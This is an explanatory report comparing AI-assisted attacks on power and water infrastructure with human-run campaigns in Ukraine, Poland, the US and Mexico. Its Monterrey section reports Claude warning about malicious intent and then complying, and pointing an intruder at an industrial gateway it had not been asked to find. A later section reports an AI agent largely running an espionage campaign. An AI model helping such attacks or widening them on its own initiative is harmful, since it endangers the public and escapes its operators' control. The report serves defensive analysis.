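# AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure: how their speed and scale compare with human-run hacking

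## How have people attacked power and water systems?

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure uses computers to attack a service that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel, health care or communications. Hostile states and criminals have mounted such attacks for years. The best-documented ones took skilled people months of work before anything visible happened. Since late 2025, attackers have also used AI systems against these targets. In an AI-assisted attack, people direct the work and an AI model writes code, analyses data or advises them. In a largely automated attack, AI agents carry out most of the steps while people choose the targets and approve some decisions. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that works through a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the results of the last. How much AI adds depends on what people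 could already do without it, which the public record documents fairly well.

### Inside a water plant

At a water plant that supplies a mid-sized town, staff read email, send bills and keep maintenance records on ordinary office computers. These computers, with the servers and data networks behind them, are the plant's information technology, or IT. A thief who gets into them can steal customer records or lock up the billing system without interrupting the water supply.

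The water depends on a different set of computers. A sensor in the storage tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer wired directly to equipment. The PLC repeatedly runs a short program that starts the pump when the water falls below a certain level and stops it when the water rises above another. Other PLCs open valves or meter out chlorine. Operators watch the process on a screen in the control room and can step in, for instance to stop a pump before a repair. The PLCs, the operators' screens and the networks between them are the plant's operational technology (OT). Engineers also use the term "industrial control systems".

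A power company has the same two halves. Its OT opens and closes circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect a line or cut it off. Most breakers are in substations, where the grid changes voltage and branches out towards customers.

A utility could in principle keep IT and OT entirely separate, but engineers want to check pumps from home, managers want production figures, and equipment suppliers want to service their machines remotely. Each of these requires a link between the two systems, which an intruder could also use to cross from one to the other.

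### From first look to physical effect

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry from start to finish, and at a power or water plant it usually has five steps. First, the attackers study who works at the plant, what equipment it runs and which contractors maintain it. Second, they get in, perhaps with a deceptive email or through a poorly protected remote-access device. Third, they move through the office network, collecting passwords until they can pass for staff. Fourth, they find a link into the control network and cross it. Finally, they cause a physical effect, which is a change in the real process such as a power cut or a loss of water pressure.

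Disrupting an industrial process takes more work than breaking into the network. Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published a model in 2015 that splits industrial intrusions into two stages. In the first, attackers break in, steal passwords and explore, but do not yet attack the industrial process. In the second, they work out how the site's equipment behaves, build something that will disturb it predictably, test it, install it and set it off. With Tim Conway, they applied the model to a real case in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The three found it somewhat reassuring that the second stage makes an attack longer, since this gives defenders more time to notice.

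Real attackers skip steps when they can. Some sites have little or no office network, so an intruder who gets through the remote-access device can reach the industrial equipment directly.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian regional power company saw their cursors move by themselves as attackers opened the breakers at the company's substations. Within half an hour the attackers had struck three regional power companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power. It was the first publicly acknowledged power cut caused by a cyberattack. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 substations offline and suspected the true number was higher. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts it at over 50.

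The attackers prepared for much longer than the visible part of the attack lasted, though exactly how long is unknown. Idaho National Laboratory says the preparation likely began with deceptive emails sent in May 2014, 575 days before the power went out. SANS and E-ISAC more cautiously say the attackers gained access more than six months before the outage. The three companies each used a different system to manage their grids, and the attackers learned to operate all three. They also wrote malicious firmware (a device's built-in software) for the converters that carry commands from the control room to the substations. SANS and E-ISAC judged with high confidence that the attackers had tested their tools in advance, probably on their own equipment.

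The attackers logged in with stolen passwords and commanded the breakers to open. They did not need an exploit, meaning code that abuses a vulnerability, or flaw, in software, and SANS and E-ISAC saw none in the incident. In *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway describe opening breakers this way as a feature rather than a vulnerability.

The attackers had also planned ways to hinder the response. They disabled the converters so that operators could not close the breakers remotely, wiped workstations, scheduled backup power supplies to shut off, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours. But according to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies were still operating their substations manually two months later, and Lee and Conway say the companies lost automation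 for almost a year.

Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, estimate that it took 20 people and 45 minutes of manual work on the day. They do not say how they reached this figure, but it is the closest this field has to a measured human baseline.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers cut power in Kyiv by hitting a single substation on the high-voltage transmission network. This time they used malware that could send commands directly to grid equipment, so no one had to operate the controls by hand. Researchers call the malware Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE. Lee and Conway describe it as human expertise turned into code that did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes.

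That is a sixtyfold speed-up, achieved without AI. The comparison somewhat overstates the malware's advantage, since the 45 minutes in 2015 covered dozens of substations at three companies and the 2016 attack struck only one substation. Lee and Conway counter that the same code could have worked at every transmission substation in the world with the same equipment. Preparation time did not shrink in proportion. Idaho National Laboratory's second *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), on the Kyiv attack, puts the attackers' first access at around the beginning of February 2016, some 300 days before the attack.

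The result was also smaller, an outage of just over an hour, though the attackers probably wanted to do more. Dragos, the industrial security company that Lee heads, thinks they cut the power to set up conditions in which equipment might be physically destroyed. Part of their plan was to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line before a fault can damage it. That part required the deepest understanding of the grid, and it failed, although the fast, automated part of the operation worked.

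Attackers have also reached industrial equipment outside Ukraine. Stuxnet had destroyed machinery years earlier, and in 2017 the Triton malware targeted a plant's safety systems. Dragos told the US Congress in 2018 that it was tracking five groups that targeted industrial control systems, and it now tracks more than twenty. Lee and Conway attribute the rise partly to better detection and partly to a real increase in attackers.

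### Volt Typhoon

Intrusions that don't cut the power are harder to notice. Hackers working for the Chinese state, whom investigators call Volt Typhoon, spent years inside US utilities' networks and, as far as the public record shows, switched nothing off. The main account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued in February 2024 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies.

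The group is confirmed to have broken into multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. It had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. Most of the access was to IT systems, but in one confirmed case the intruders had moved on to a control system and could have reached a second.

CISA and its partners describe a hacking group that worked patiently and by hand. The group studied a target's network and staff before breaking in, then relied mainly on tools already on the victim's machines. Its members typed commands, adjusted them and tried again. After that, the group did very little except return to check that it still had access. In one network, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. Some victims were small organisations with little security that provided critical services to larger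 organisations or important locations.

Spies usually steal information, but these intruders showed little interest in anything except passwords and the layout of the network. From that and the choice of targets, the US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to cause disruption in a future crisis or war with the United States. This is a judgement about intent and has not been confirmed by an outage. A group that plans to wait for a war gains little from breaking in faster, though it might gain from monitoring more networks with the same staff.

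### Poland, December 2025

By contrast, the attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 was conspicuous, destructive and spread over dozens of sites. It came during cold weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compared it to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later. The attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company that seems to have been a target of opportunity.

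At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the grid. These substations are unstaffed and managed remotely. The attackers damaged the controllers there, so the grid operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The turbines and panels kept producing electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but calculated that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

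Investigators found signs of intruders at the large heating plant dating back to March 2025, months before the winter attack. The intruders were particularly interested in industrial automation, though investigators could not fully confirm that the spring and winter activity came from the same people. In the winter attack, the attackers released a wiper, malware that destroys files, across the internal network. Security software stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly altered version, which also failed. Incident reports rarely capture a human team reacting to a defence in the middle of an attack, as this one did.

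Another victim took longer to identify. A steam turbine and the process water treatment system stopped at around seven that morning at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, and the plant first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated further, which took more than three months. It published its findings in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

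The intruders had reached this plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network run by the grid operator. CERT Polska had never seen that route used in a real attack. The intruders explored the plant's control network for about a week, over Christmas. They became active at about 5:30 on December 29, and by about 7:00 had stopped PLCs and set a password that locked the operators out. Staff began recovery at around 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and reloaded the controllers from backups. The attackers left at about 10:10. No customer lost heat or electricity.

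People chose the targets in the Polish attack and explored the networks, and CERT Polska describes some of the login attempts as most likely manual. Scripts carried out much of the destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers' software appears to have gone through the devices in numerical order and stopped when it failed on one, as a simple script would. CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had likely written one function in the wiper used at the manufacturing company, which differs in style from the rest of the code and contains comments that make no sense. The attackers apparently chose the function's method because it looked faster than overwriting whole files, but it was significantly slower. AI therefore probably played some part in the attack, but nothing in the public evidence suggests that it made the attack possible or larger.

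Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska points to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, Sandworm (The Hacker News, 2026).

### The four cases side by side

| Case | Preparation | Effort | Sites | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015 | More than 6 months, possibly 19 | About 20 people working by hand for 45 minutes | Three companies; at least 27 substations, probably over 50 | 225,000 customers without power, for up to six hours |
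| Ukraine 2016 | About 300 days | Team size unknown; malware acted in 45 seconds | One substation | Power cut of just over an hour |
| Volt Typhoon (as of February 2024) | Footholds of at least five years in some networks | Team size unknown; sustained manual work | Multiple organisations, number not published | Access, mostly to IT; no physical effect reported |
| Poland 2025 | From about a week at the smaller heating plant to as much as nine months at the larger | Team size unknown; destruction partly automated | At least 30 wind and solar farms, two heating plants, one manufacturer | Remote control lost; one turbine briefly stopped; no customer lost power or heat |

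Human teams have already attacked many sites at once. In 2015 they had enough people to work on three companies in parallel, and in 2025 they used scripts against a list of similar sites. All the Polish wind and solar farms had the same make of remote-access device, and CERT Polska notes that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites. An attacker who has broken into one such site can therefore reuse much of that work on the next.

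The number of sites attacked is a poor guide to the harm. Attacking one substation in 2016 caused a blackout, but attacking more than 30 sites in 2025 did not. Much less is documented about attacks on water systems than on electricity systems. Of these four cases, only Volt Typhoon involved water utilities, and the agencies reported access but no interruption of supply. Attacks on US water systems followed in 2026.

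### What AI might change

*The Coming AI Hackers*, a 2021 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, usefully distinguishes changes in speed, scale, scope and sophistication. It uses "hacking" broadly, to include the search for loopholes in tax codes and financial rules. Applied to intrusions, speed is how quickly an attacker acts, and scale is how many targets the attacker can handle at once. Scope is the range of tasks one system can take on, and sophistication is how complex a plan it can devise and carry out.

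Four years later Schneier returned to the list with two other security specialists. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argued that an AI agent can be useful to an attacker by excelling in just one of the four, and they expected agents to excel eventually in all of them. Their examples included a US government competition in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time, and a criminal who had used Anthropic's model Claude to break into networks, pick out data worth stealing and set the ransom. None of their examples involved a PLC, a substation or a pump. They thought the most skilled humans would probably keep an edge for now, and called their own forecasts speculation.

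For *The Big One*, published in February 2026, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several named water and electricity as targets. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, thought attackers would concentrate on a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use their best offensive tools on everything. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, said AI was scaling up existing weaknesses rather than creating an entirely new kind of risk.

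This debate involves four claims, about speed, scale, knowledge and restraint. The first two come directly from Schneier's list. The claim about knowledge draws on two other items in the list, scope and sophistication, which are hard to tell apart in the evidence an incident leaves behind. Nothing in the list corresponds to the claim about restraint.

1. **Speed.** AI agents complete an intrusion in less time than a human team and react to defenders faster than defenders can respond. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios that AI tools would help adversaries burrow into sensitive systems faster and turn off the lights.

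2. **Scale.** With AI agents, one attacker can work against many utilities at the same time, where a human team has to divide its people among them.

3. **Knowledge.** AI supplies expertise that attackers would otherwise lack, both about flaws in software and about industrial equipment. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, argues that infrastructure has been hard to attack because the attacker must understand the physical process as well as the software, and that AI lowers this barrier.

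4. **Restraint.** Handing the work to a machine weakens the scruples that might hold a person back. Someone who opens breakers by hand knows what each click does, while someone who gives an agent a goal may never look at the places it affects. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, described to Axios an attacker who simply asks a model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then tries to knock them offline. Paul Nakasone, who once led the National Security Agency, raised a related danger in which nobody makes the choice at all: a state that has already broken into systems critical to food or water loses control of its agent, and the agent causes an outage by accident.

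## What have attackers done with AI against utilities so far?

The public debate about AI-enabled attacks on utilities rests largely on three sets of events in 2026. In Mexico, an intruder used commercial AI models inside a water company's network. In the United States, attackers tampered with the controllers of water systems in many states. In August, US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI-written scripts against controllers made by Siemens. AI's role differed greatly across these events, though some accounts conflate them.

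| Case | What AI did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Most of the technical work, including spotting an industrial gateway | Set the tasks, gave feedback, turned to other targets when the gateway held | Office network compromised; control systems not reached |
| US water systems, 2026 | Nothing that any source shows | Prepared for 18 months, then altered controllers by hand | Pressure changes, boil-water notices, manual operation |
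| Siemens controllers, US warning of August 2026 | Wrote scripts for attacking controllers | Looked for exposed controllers and used the scripts on them | Reconnaissance and preparation; no disruption reported |

### Monterrey, January 2026

In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered a large collection of files from servers used by an unknown hacker. The files recorded a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to mid-February. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area, and Gambit brought in specialists from Dragos, an industrial security firm, to examine that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered artefacts, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

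The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and run them, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the data that came back and write it up in structured Spanish. The intruder then used those write-ups to set Claude's next tasks, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026).

Once inside the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that carries data between plant equipment and the office network and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. The intruder had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, but Claude recognised the gateway, rated it highly because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended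 it as a priority target. Dragos found that Claude had identified it within hours of gaining access to the network.

Claude then analyzed the gateway's login page, which was protected by a single password, and suggested guessing it. It read the supplier's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The intruder gave up on the gateway and went back to stealing data elsewhere. SecurityWeek adds that investigators found no sign that the intruder had accessed any control system or could see what the plant was doing.

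The intrusion therefore stopped at the crossing from the office network into the control network.

The logs also show how the person and the models shared the work. Across the whole Mexican campaign, Check Point Research reports 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. On average, the attacker stepped in about every five commands, or 32 times a session. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* puts Claude's share of the remote commands at around 75%. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the operator as directing every stage of the intrusion. The figures cover all the victims together, so the split at the water utility may have been different.

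Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but then complied, according to a news report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. CSIS puts the time from Claude's refusal to a live attack at 40 minutes. Anthropic later investigated and banned the accounts.

Much of what Claude produced was software. The main program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, for jobs such as collecting passwords and searching databases. Claude named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR" and kept revising it as the intruder reported what had worked. A separate system, for sending orders to hijacked machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos, an experienced investigator, estimates that the AI cut development time from days or weeks to hours, but nobody timed a human team on the same job.

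Dragos was less impressed by the techniques themselves, which were already public and, in many cases, well documented. It concluded that current AI models give attackers no new capability specific to industrial systems. It also said its investigations had not found AI that breaks into and disrupts infrastructure on its own, and that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype about this.

Dragos was concerned that the AI had pointed an ordinary data thief towards a water plant. On the page introducing its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos writes that the intruder had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that the AI provided it. This is consistent with the finding of no new capability, because specialists already had that knowledge. Far more attackers work on office networks than on industrial ones, and Dragos expects AI to send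 more of those office-network attackers towards plants.

The Monterrey case partly supports that worry. A skilled human might also have noticed the gateway. Dragos says that mapping a network by hand takes considerably longer, but it gives no figure. The attempt also failed against a password, which is one of the simplest defences. With a weaker password, the intruder would have reached a page from which staff can control equipment. It is impossible to say whether the intruder, who had shown no interest in pumps, would have touched anything there.

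### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

Volt Typhoon broke into US water companies without interrupting supply, but in 2026 other attackers interfered with equipment. On 7 April, US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) reachable from the internet in the water, energy, food and government sectors. The attacks had already disrupted operations and cost victims money, according to VPNCentral's *Iran-linked CyberAv3ngers targets water utilities and industrial controllers across the US*.

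Attacks on water systems multiplied over the summer. Kovacs (2026) reported in *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks* that CISA knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. By early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, according to Greig (2026) in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. The two counts measure different things, because attackers can target a system without getting in.

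Reported effects included changes in water pressure, notices telling households to boil their water, and plants that staff had to run by hand. Utilities issue boil-water notices after a loss of pressure because contaminated water can then seep into the pipes.

A power plant in the United Kingdom was also reportedly shut down for four days. That would be far longer than either of the Ukrainian power cuts, though a grid can often lose a single plant without any customer losing power. Investigators have found that an Iran-linked group targeted British energy organisations, so the group may be connected to the shutdown, but this finding does not prove that it was.

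Iran was an early suspect in the US attacks. In August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described them as the suspected work of Iran-linked groups. By December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) attributed earlier attacks on US water utilities to one such group, CyberAv3ngers, without describing its role as only suspected.

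### CyberAv3ngers

CyberAv3ngers is a public identity affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the country's armed forces. According to a US government advisory, IC3 (2023), it has claimed numerous attacks on infrastructure, mainly water and energy, in the United States, Israel and elsewhere. An IRGC unit called the Shahid Kaveh Group appears to carry out the intrusions, while CyberAv3ngers publicises them with screenshots and taunts, according to research summarised in The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026). Security companies also track the hackers as Bauxite, GreenJuliett and Storm-0784, among other names.

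In late 2023 CyberAv3ngers was known for defacing the screens of industrial devices with an ideological message. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, published on 30 November 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the group's shift from defacement to manipulating safety controls. Unit 42 worked with Siemens's product security team and found that the group had targeted water, wastewater and energy organisations in the US and the UK.

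Unit 42 documents 18 months of preparation by CyberAv3ngers, from February 2025 to August 2026. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) describes how the group built up a rotating fleet of more than 65 rented servers and equipped it with commercial engineering software. The group had leased some of the servers more than two years before a government advisory exposed the campaign. Between March and June 2026, it installed software for another family of industrial equipment on one workstation roughly every month. The group, which had started with a single manufacturer's controllers, could now work with several manufacturers' equipment.

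It also scouted widely. On one day in November 2025, nine of its servers sent 4,423 coordinated probes to 16 organisations. In March 2026, its machines exchanged messages with industrial networks belonging to US state governments and universities.

The attacks needed no special malware. The controllers were reachable from the internet, and IntelFusions reports that Unit 42 thinks the attackers probably connected with the same kind of software that plant engineers use. Once connected, they could copy, change or delete a controller's program and falsify the readings on operators' screens. US officials found that the attackers also rewrote safety logic, which weakened alarms and left operators unable to see or control the process.

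In Ukraine in 2015, attackers had to get through three companies' office networks before they could open a breaker. They can skip most of that work at a water utility whose controller is connected directly to the internet. The hardest part is knowing what to change once connected, and CyberAv3ngers spent a year and a half equipping itself for that. The long preparation and short attack resemble the Ukrainian and Polish cases more than anything that depends on AI.

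### Did AI play a part in the water attacks?

No source shows that the group used AI in these attacks. IntelFusions describes the interference with controllers as "hands-on-keyboard" work, meaning that people typed the commands. The link between AI and these attacks is based on what the group has done at other times.

In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers. The users had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment and had it draft scripts. Two years later, the security company Recorded Future found signs that the group had moved from personal chatbot accounts to AI tools on its own servers. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that machines the group probably used hosted chat applications set up for Persian speakers and a gateway that offers several AI models through one interface. Recorded Future also saw servers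 in the group's network communicating with infrastructure that hosts Claude, but stressed that it had not confirmed any specific misuse.

Recorded Future found the gateway in October 2026, three months after the July attacks on water systems. The ChatGPT accounts were closed almost two years before those attacks. Neither discovery shows that the group was using AI that summer, although it would be surprising if hackers who used a chatbot in 2024 had stopped by 2026.

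It is also unclear whether AI played a role in the group's next reported operation. On 11 and 12 October, attackers changed settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France, causing fires and ruining food. Losses were estimated in the tens of millions of euros. France blamed Shahid Kaveh. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an Israeli incident responder told the US broadcaster NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand such equipment quickly. But Recorded Future had not determined whether AI played any role in the attacks, and had not linked the attacks to the servers it was watching.

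The war between Iran and the United States is a simpler possible explanation for the increase in Iranian attacks. Sean Tufts of the industrial security company Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving more of the rise in industrial hacking than AI was, and that the hackers had "taken the gloves off". A group that already had the skill to damage water systems may have become willing to use it.

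### The August warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and Environmental Protection Agency issued a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It is the US government's most direct statement about AI in attacks on industrial equipment. Many summaries leave out some of what it covers and suggest it covers things it doesn't.

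The agencies describe an active threat from attackers who search the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers rely on known flaws. They use AI to write scripts from publicly available information and disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Their most frequent targets are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

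The agencies do not report any disruption. They think the attackers are probably studying targets, testing their scripts against particular models of controller and preparing to cause harm later. The attackers have already read data from controllers and written data to them, perhaps to test what they could do. By the agencies' account, then, AI-written scripts have reached working industrial controllers, which Claude never managed to do in Monterrey.

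The advisory does not say how many victims there were, name the attackers, or explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons for withholding such evidence, but outsiders cannot check the claim the way they can check Dragos's account of Monterrey.

The advisory does not name the attackers, which has led others to do so. Anomali's *Iranian Cyber Operations Enter a Dangerous New Phase*, a security company's blog post, says the agencies confirmed that the attackers are suspected of ties to the IRGC, but the agencies had not confirmed this. Greig, a reporter, was more careful and noted that the advisory names nobody, but also wrote that it appeared to extend the water campaign to other industries.

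The two could well be connected. In July, federal agencies said that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting several manufacturers' controllers, including Siemens's, and in the August advisory they described the Siemens activity as part of a wider threat. But Siemens controllers are common, and many groups have reason to study them. If the same people were behind both, AI-written scripts might have helped to change the water pressure in American towns. No public evidence establishes that, and the agencies have not claimed it.

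Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial systems for weaknesses, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half takes little work once the first is done. That conflicts with Assante and Lee's 2015 model, in which developing and testing a physical effect is a long, separate stage. Both can be right about different targets. Switching off a pump through an exposed controller takes little development, but the attackers who targeted Kyiv's transmission grid in 2016 were well prepared and still failed to destroy equipment.

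### How investigators infer that an attacker used AI

A utility that finds an altered controller can see what changed but usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI model wrote the change, so investigators look elsewhere for evidence of AI use.

The best evidence comes from the attacker's own records. In the Mexican case, Gambit recovered both the prompts and the commands that followed, so Dragos could tell that nobody had asked Claude to look for industrial systems. Such records turn up only when an attacker is careless, so they may not be representative of better-organised groups. They also leave out whatever the attacker did elsewhere. Accounts of the Mexican campaign disagree even on basic facts. Most list nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos counts 11 government organisations and the water utility. Most describe a lone hacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI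 to steal hundreds of millions* describes a small group.

AI companies hold a second kind of record, because they can see what their customers type. Those records led to OpenAI's ban on the CyberAv3ngers accounts and to Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 of an espionage campaign that Claude had largely carried out. A provider can see what a user requested but may not know what the user did with the answer. It has no record when attackers run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machines. Outsiders also have to trust the provider's account. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the Anthropic disclosure, which didn't include technical traces they could search for themselves.

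Where neither kind of record exists, analysts may have only the code as evidence. Polish investigators relied on it when they judged that a language model had probably written part of the December 2025 wiper. Their inference is reasonable but uncertain, since people also write odd code and can tidy up what a model gives them. Code also doesn't show whether the attacker used AI for research or planning. When a model wrote the code, the attacker is also harder to identify. CSIS points out that AI-written code looks much alike whoever requested it, and that AI can remove the language errors and habits that analysts use to recognise a group.

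Recorded Future's work on the Iranian group relied on network traffic and what it could see of the group's servers. From the outside, a connection to a server that hosts Claude looks much the same whether the user wants an attack script or a translation.

Speed can also be a sign of AI use. The Siemens advisory suggests watching for connection patterns that look more like an automated script than a human operator. But attackers were automating their work long before they had language models, as in Kyiv in 2016. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that his company was seeing more probing of industrial equipment, but that it was hard to tell how much of it AI was driving.

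Victims' defences have revealed very little about attackers' use of AI. Check Point Research found that every AI-assisted operation in its review of March and April 2026 came to light through an attacker's mistake or a provider's monitoring. The commands an AI runs look enough like a skilled person's to pass unnoticed.

The public evidence from the US water campaign consists of altered controllers and outside observations of rented servers. Neither would be likely to reveal chatbot use, so the lack of any sign of AI is weak evidence that the attackers did without it. Some reports probably also exaggerate AI's role, because many of the firms that report AI-enabled attacks sell protection against them, and a frightening new technology is more newsworthy than a controller left exposed to the internet.

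### Cheaper methods or a new capability?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS argues that fear of AI attacks built on such discoveries is understandable but misplaced for now, because AI mostly gives attackers a faster and cheaper way of doing what they did before. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most of these used existing methods.

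The essay's examples support this fairly well. A Russian state group built AI into a piece of malware, but CrowdStrike judged that this did not make it meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. Two ransomware families had the same encryption flaws because both came from one AI tool's templates, and less skilled criminals often cannot spot such mistakes. On this view, AI most helps mid-level groups, which have enough skill to check a model's output but too few people to match the speed and scale of the best groups.

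In the Siemens advisory, the US agencies call the use of AI to write attack scripts "an evolution in threat actor capabilities" and say it dramatically cuts the expertise and time required. They add that it helps attackers try new routes and adapt to defences.

The agencies describe known flaws and public information, much as CSIS would expect, and both accept that AI lets more people mount attacks. They disagree about how much that matters. CSIS draws mainly on phishing, ransomware and fraud, which already had plenty of capable attackers. Few people have ever known how to attack a controller, so the same saving in effort could make more difference there. The agencies give no measurements to show that it has, and "dramatically" is their judgement.

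CSIS is less convincing when it calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". In November 2026, Recorded Future counted almost 3,000 servers running ARTEX, a freely available AI agent that needs little human help to break into systems. The FBI had also warned about criminals using it, according to IntelFusions. A server running the agent is not a confirmed attack, and IntelFusions mentions no utility victims in describing the count or the warning. But such tools are now available, and the Mexican operator's method of typing a new instruction every few commands may soon be outdated.

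## How much faster is an intrusion when AI does the work?

The intruder in Monterrey typed a new instruction about every five commands, so the attack could go only as fast as one person could read the results and reply. Newer agents need much less supervision. Security companies, an AI developer and a government laboratory have published figures on how much time this saves. These figures measure different kinds of speed, and one kind can increase greatly while another barely changes.

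### Three kinds of speed

An attacker's action rate is the number of commands or requests issued in a given time. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike estimates that people at keyboards issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*).

Reaction time is how long the attacker takes to try something else after a step fails or a defender blocks it. Columbus describes an AI agent that was blocked inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation and changed tactics 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. One agent picked each task and another carried it out, so no human had to read an error message and think of an alternative.

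Human teams also react when they are blocked. When security software stopped the wiper at the Polish heating plant in December 2025, the attackers came back the same day with an altered version. That probably took them much longer than 29 seconds, but they were rewriting malware, whereas the agent in Argentina only changed its route. Because the tasks were so different, the ratio of the two times would be a very poor measure of how much faster AI is.

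An operation lasts from the first study of a target to the theft or physical effect. Speeding up some of its steps shortens it substantially only if those steps took up much of the time. In Kyiv in 2016, a sixtyfold speed-up saved 44 minutes in an operation that had taken about 300 days to prepare.

A high action rate can also be wasted. Claude's automated password guesses in Monterrey all failed, and a faster guesser would have failed sooner.

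An AI agent's response time can be much shorter than the average time between its actions, even in a short attack. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, told a conference in September 2026 that an AI agent had carried out a complete attack on one of the company's decoys in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Columbus reports that the agent could respond in less than half a second, but the decoy logged 94 events, an average of one every eight seconds. The rest of the time was presumably spent waiting for commands to finish and for the model to work out what to do next. Amazon had set up the decoy to attract attackers, so no one was trying to stop the agent.

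### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. It concluded with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attempts on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic mentions no power or water utilities among the targets.

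People chose the targets and built a framework around Claude that divided each attack into small technical jobs. Several copies of Claude worked on these jobs, mostly with security tools that anyone can download. The framework tracked progress and fed the results of one job into the next.

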